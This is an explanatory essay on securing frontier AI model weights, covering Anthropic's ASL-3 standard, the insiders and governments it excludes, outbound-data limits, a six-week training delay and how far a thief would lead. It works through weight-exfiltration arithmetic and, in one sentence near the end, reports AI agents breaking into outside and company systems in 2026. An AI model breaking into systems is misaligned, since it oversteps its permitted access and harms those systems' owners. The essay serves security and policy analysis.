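ASL-3's security requirements are closest to RAND's level 3. They are meant to protect the model weights from criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and governments whose broad attacks don't specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic's two-party control works much as the company recommended on the day of the hearing, and employees must log in with a physical security key. Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on its staff's computers, requires extra reviews of changes to sensitive code, and sets up decoys to attract intruders. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

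Anthropic considered its limits on outgoing data more experimental, and they were still preliminary in May 2025. The limits slow a thief down and can reveal a theft through unusual traffic. The company expected to lower them until a thief would find it very hard to steal the weights before someone noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on computers with no outside connection.

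A limit on outgoing data cannot be lower than the traffic customers need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends its customers a million word fragments a second at four bytes each, or four megabytes a second. A thief who replaced all of that traffic with weights could remove a three-terabyte model in under nine days, though customers would notice at once. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take more than two years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. The limits can therefore work well even for a busy service, provided the company checks that the outgoing data really consists of answers.

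### Whom it does not stop

Anthropic's standard does not cover theft by governments that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic narrowed its policy to exclude these insiders only days before it released Opus 4. The standard therefore omits the employees best placed to steal the weights, though it covers others who would find theft difficult. Two-party control still applies to the excluded insiders, but Anthropic does not promise that it is enough to stop them.

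Anthropic said it excluded foreign governments because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could do. This is sensible for biological weapons, since a government that wants them can hire biologists. It is a weaker answer to the worry about losing a technological lead, and it assumes that the government keeps its copy of the model to itself. The National Security Agency failed to keep its own hacking tools to itself. Strangers published them in 2017, and criminals and other states then used them around the world.

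Critics also doubt that Anthropic met even the narrower standard. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and other large companies, some of which sell competing models. The critics argue that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access to the machines could extract the weights, and that corporate spies are among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. The promise does not cover sophisticated insiders, and the definition of that term, read literally, might include thousands of data-centre workers, while a reader would expect it to include perhaps a hundred people.

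Defenders of the company reply that "access" was intended to mean authorised access to the weights, so data-centre workers without it are covered, and that they believe the protection is good enough. They add that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in that design. The critics answer that computers have often failed to withstand people who can take them apart. The critics have a good point about the wording, which Anthropic could have made clearer. Showing whether the servers would resist such an attack would require tests on the machines that hold Claude, and neither side could point to one.

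The public evidence about other companies consists mostly of plans. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended only RAND's level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research. By mid-2025, OpenAI had reportedly moved some of its most sensitive work to isolated computers and blocked unapproved outside connections. Neither is as specific as Saunders's testimony in 2024 that hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its best models. The claim that companies can secure their models is therefore plausible up to about level 3, at least for a company that tries hard, but nobody has shown it for levels 4 and 5.

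### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies should slow down, and he listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

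Anthropic delayed the training because it had decided that the next generation of models needed better security than it had at the time. That was a frank admission from a company that had asked Congress for stringent standards three years earlier. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no theft prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees off work on more powerful models, and that their new tasks included alignment.

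Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, a delay that only improved security would have to cut the chance of theft by 12 to 23 percentage points to preserve as much of the lead, on average, as it used up, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. The case for delay is stronger if the improvements also protect later models, and if one counts the harm thieves could do with an unrestricted copy.

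It was also voluntary, and no rival had to match it. The essay proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Security is not a separate principle, although Amodei would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. To hold back China, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, which Mowshowitz (2026) names in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. All three bills concern chips or the machines that make them.

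### How far ahead a thief would be

Russell told the senators in 2023 that China had mostly built copycat systems much worse than the originals. By late 2026 that was no longer a fair description. When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that three leading American models scored 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot published the weights in November.

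The Americans soon pulled ahead again. By early December, Kimi trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two gaps may not be on exactly the same scale, and such comparisons depend heavily on who released a model most recently.

A more useful measure is how long open-weight models take to reach a score that a closed model already had. By that measure, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cited the four-month figure from Mozilla's report. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months was an upper range for Chinese models in general. The estimates differ because they use different tests and models, but all are far shorter than the 3.3 to 4.4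 years that Amodei's 2023 growth rates implied for a follower with a hundredth of the computing power.

The shorter estimates all compare models that the public can use, but a thief inside a company's network could take a better, unreleased model. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures on three models it had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the figures, gives their scores on the company's own index of general ability. The November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5, had scored 169.9 in June.

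The released models had gained 9.5 points in about five months, or 1.9 a month. At that pace, the unreleased model was about three and a half months ahead of Fable 5.2. With Raschka's three months added, a thief who stole the unreleased model would be between six and seven months ahead of someone who downloaded Kimi. This estimate is rough because it combines two different scales, but it suggests that the public gap understates the value of a theft by about half.

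A thief can also improve a stolen model, so it stays valuable longer than one would expect from comparing it with newer models. AI companies first train a model to predict text, then train it to solve problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gain came mostly from reinforcement learning. A thief with skilled researchers and enough chips could continue that training on a stolen copy, but a criminal gang probably could not.

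### How much comes from algorithms

Amodei reported in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. That rate now looks too low for AI as a whole. Epoch AI estimated a sixfold yearly gain and MIRI a gain of 16 to 60 times, and even an older estimate was threefold. MIRI's range is the least certain because it depends a good deal on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power inefficiently, so later models could match them with much less.

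Amodei's figure may still have been about right for the progress that people could see in 2023. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the experiment left out reinforcement learning and whatever companies kept secret, and its largest training runs used only a ten-millionth of the computation in a run of 10²⁶ operations.

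The secret part of AI development has probably grown. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. General ability did not speed up by nearly as much, and researchers do not agree on why. A rival would want to know what OpenAI changed.

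*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) mainly discusses how companies could agree on limits, but it also includes Anthropic figures that bear directly on the 2023 testimony. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

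An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. A terrorist group could not acquire that many, but a government or a large company could, even if it had to smuggle some of them.

The disclosure is also a problem for laws that use computing power to decide which models are dangerous, as Bengio had suggested for his register. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵, which the European Union already uses. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN feared that international agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips might soon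 fail, because groups too small to monitor would be enough for training. Someone pointed out in reply that "most" still allows for the very largest Claude models having used more.

### Chips, weights and research secrets

Faster progress in algorithms changes what is most worth guarding. Suppose that a follower's training methods are out of date, and that it tries to make up for this with more chips. The number it needs depends on how quickly methods improve:

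| Age of the follower's methods | Chips needed if efficiency doubles yearly | Chips needed if it rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| One year | 2 times | 6 times |
| Two years | 4 times | 36 times |

By Amodei's 2023 figure, stealing a year's worth of secret methods would help the follower's training as much as doubling its supply of chips. By Epoch AI's figure, it would help as much as multiplying that supply by six. The secrets are also far easier to carry than chips. Some fit in a sentence, as Toner told the Senate, so limits on outgoing data do not stop a researcher who remembers them.

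Stolen weights lose their value sooner when progress is fast, because newer models overtake them. Still, of the three, only weights give a thief a working frontier model the same day. Anthropic has said that weights are only one part of its security programme, but ASL-3 and the state laws both set their standards for weights. The Pentagon's future rules are broader because they must also cover training methods.

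The case for guarding chips is mixed. Followers make up for a shortage of chips sooner when methods improve quickly, so export controls delay any particular capability less than Amodei's figures suggested. But Kaplan described computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. A country short of chips discovers fewer methods of its own, can run fewer copies of a stolen model, and has more reason to steal. Chip controls and security against spies support each other, as Amodei argued in 2023, though he did not treat research secrets as a separate part of the supply chain.

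### Whether guarding weights still matters

The best argument that protecting models from theft matters less than the witnesses implied is that attackers can get much of what they want without stealing anything. Amodei described several routes to a dangerous model in 2023, and adapting an open one has become by far the easiest. A terrorist who cannot break into Anthropic can download an open model that is three to seven months behind, remove its safeguards, and be in much the same position as a thief, some months later. A foreign company can learn a good deal from the answers a rival's model gives the public, and can hire the rival's researchers. There is still no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights, while open-weight models that would have led the field a year earlier are on computers all over the world. Bringing every leading company up to RAND's security level 5 tomorrow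 would be very expensive and would give the public some months of protection.

The opposite case depends on how much can happen in those months. Companies now hold back some of their most dangerous models, so a theft could release a model that its developer had judged unsafe for the public. More importantly, AI models increasingly help to build their successors. A government that stole one would gain the equivalent of a large research staff as well as a product, and could use it to find the methods it had failed to steal. The lead from a single theft might then grow instead of shrinking. The thief also doesn't have to be a person. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that AI agents themselves broke into outside and company systems in 2026.

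Whether slowing down achieves anything also depends on security. Amodei's argument about breathing room was mostly hypothetical in 2023, when no company was pausing. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the whole industry to move more slowly.

The second case seems stronger for governments, and the first for terrorists. Most of Amodei's testimony was about attackers who could not build a model themselves, and open-weight models have reduced the need for theft most among these attackers. A government with its own researchers and tens of thousands of chips could do far more with a stolen model in 2026 than in 2023, and Anthropic did not promise in its 2025 standard to stop such an attacker.
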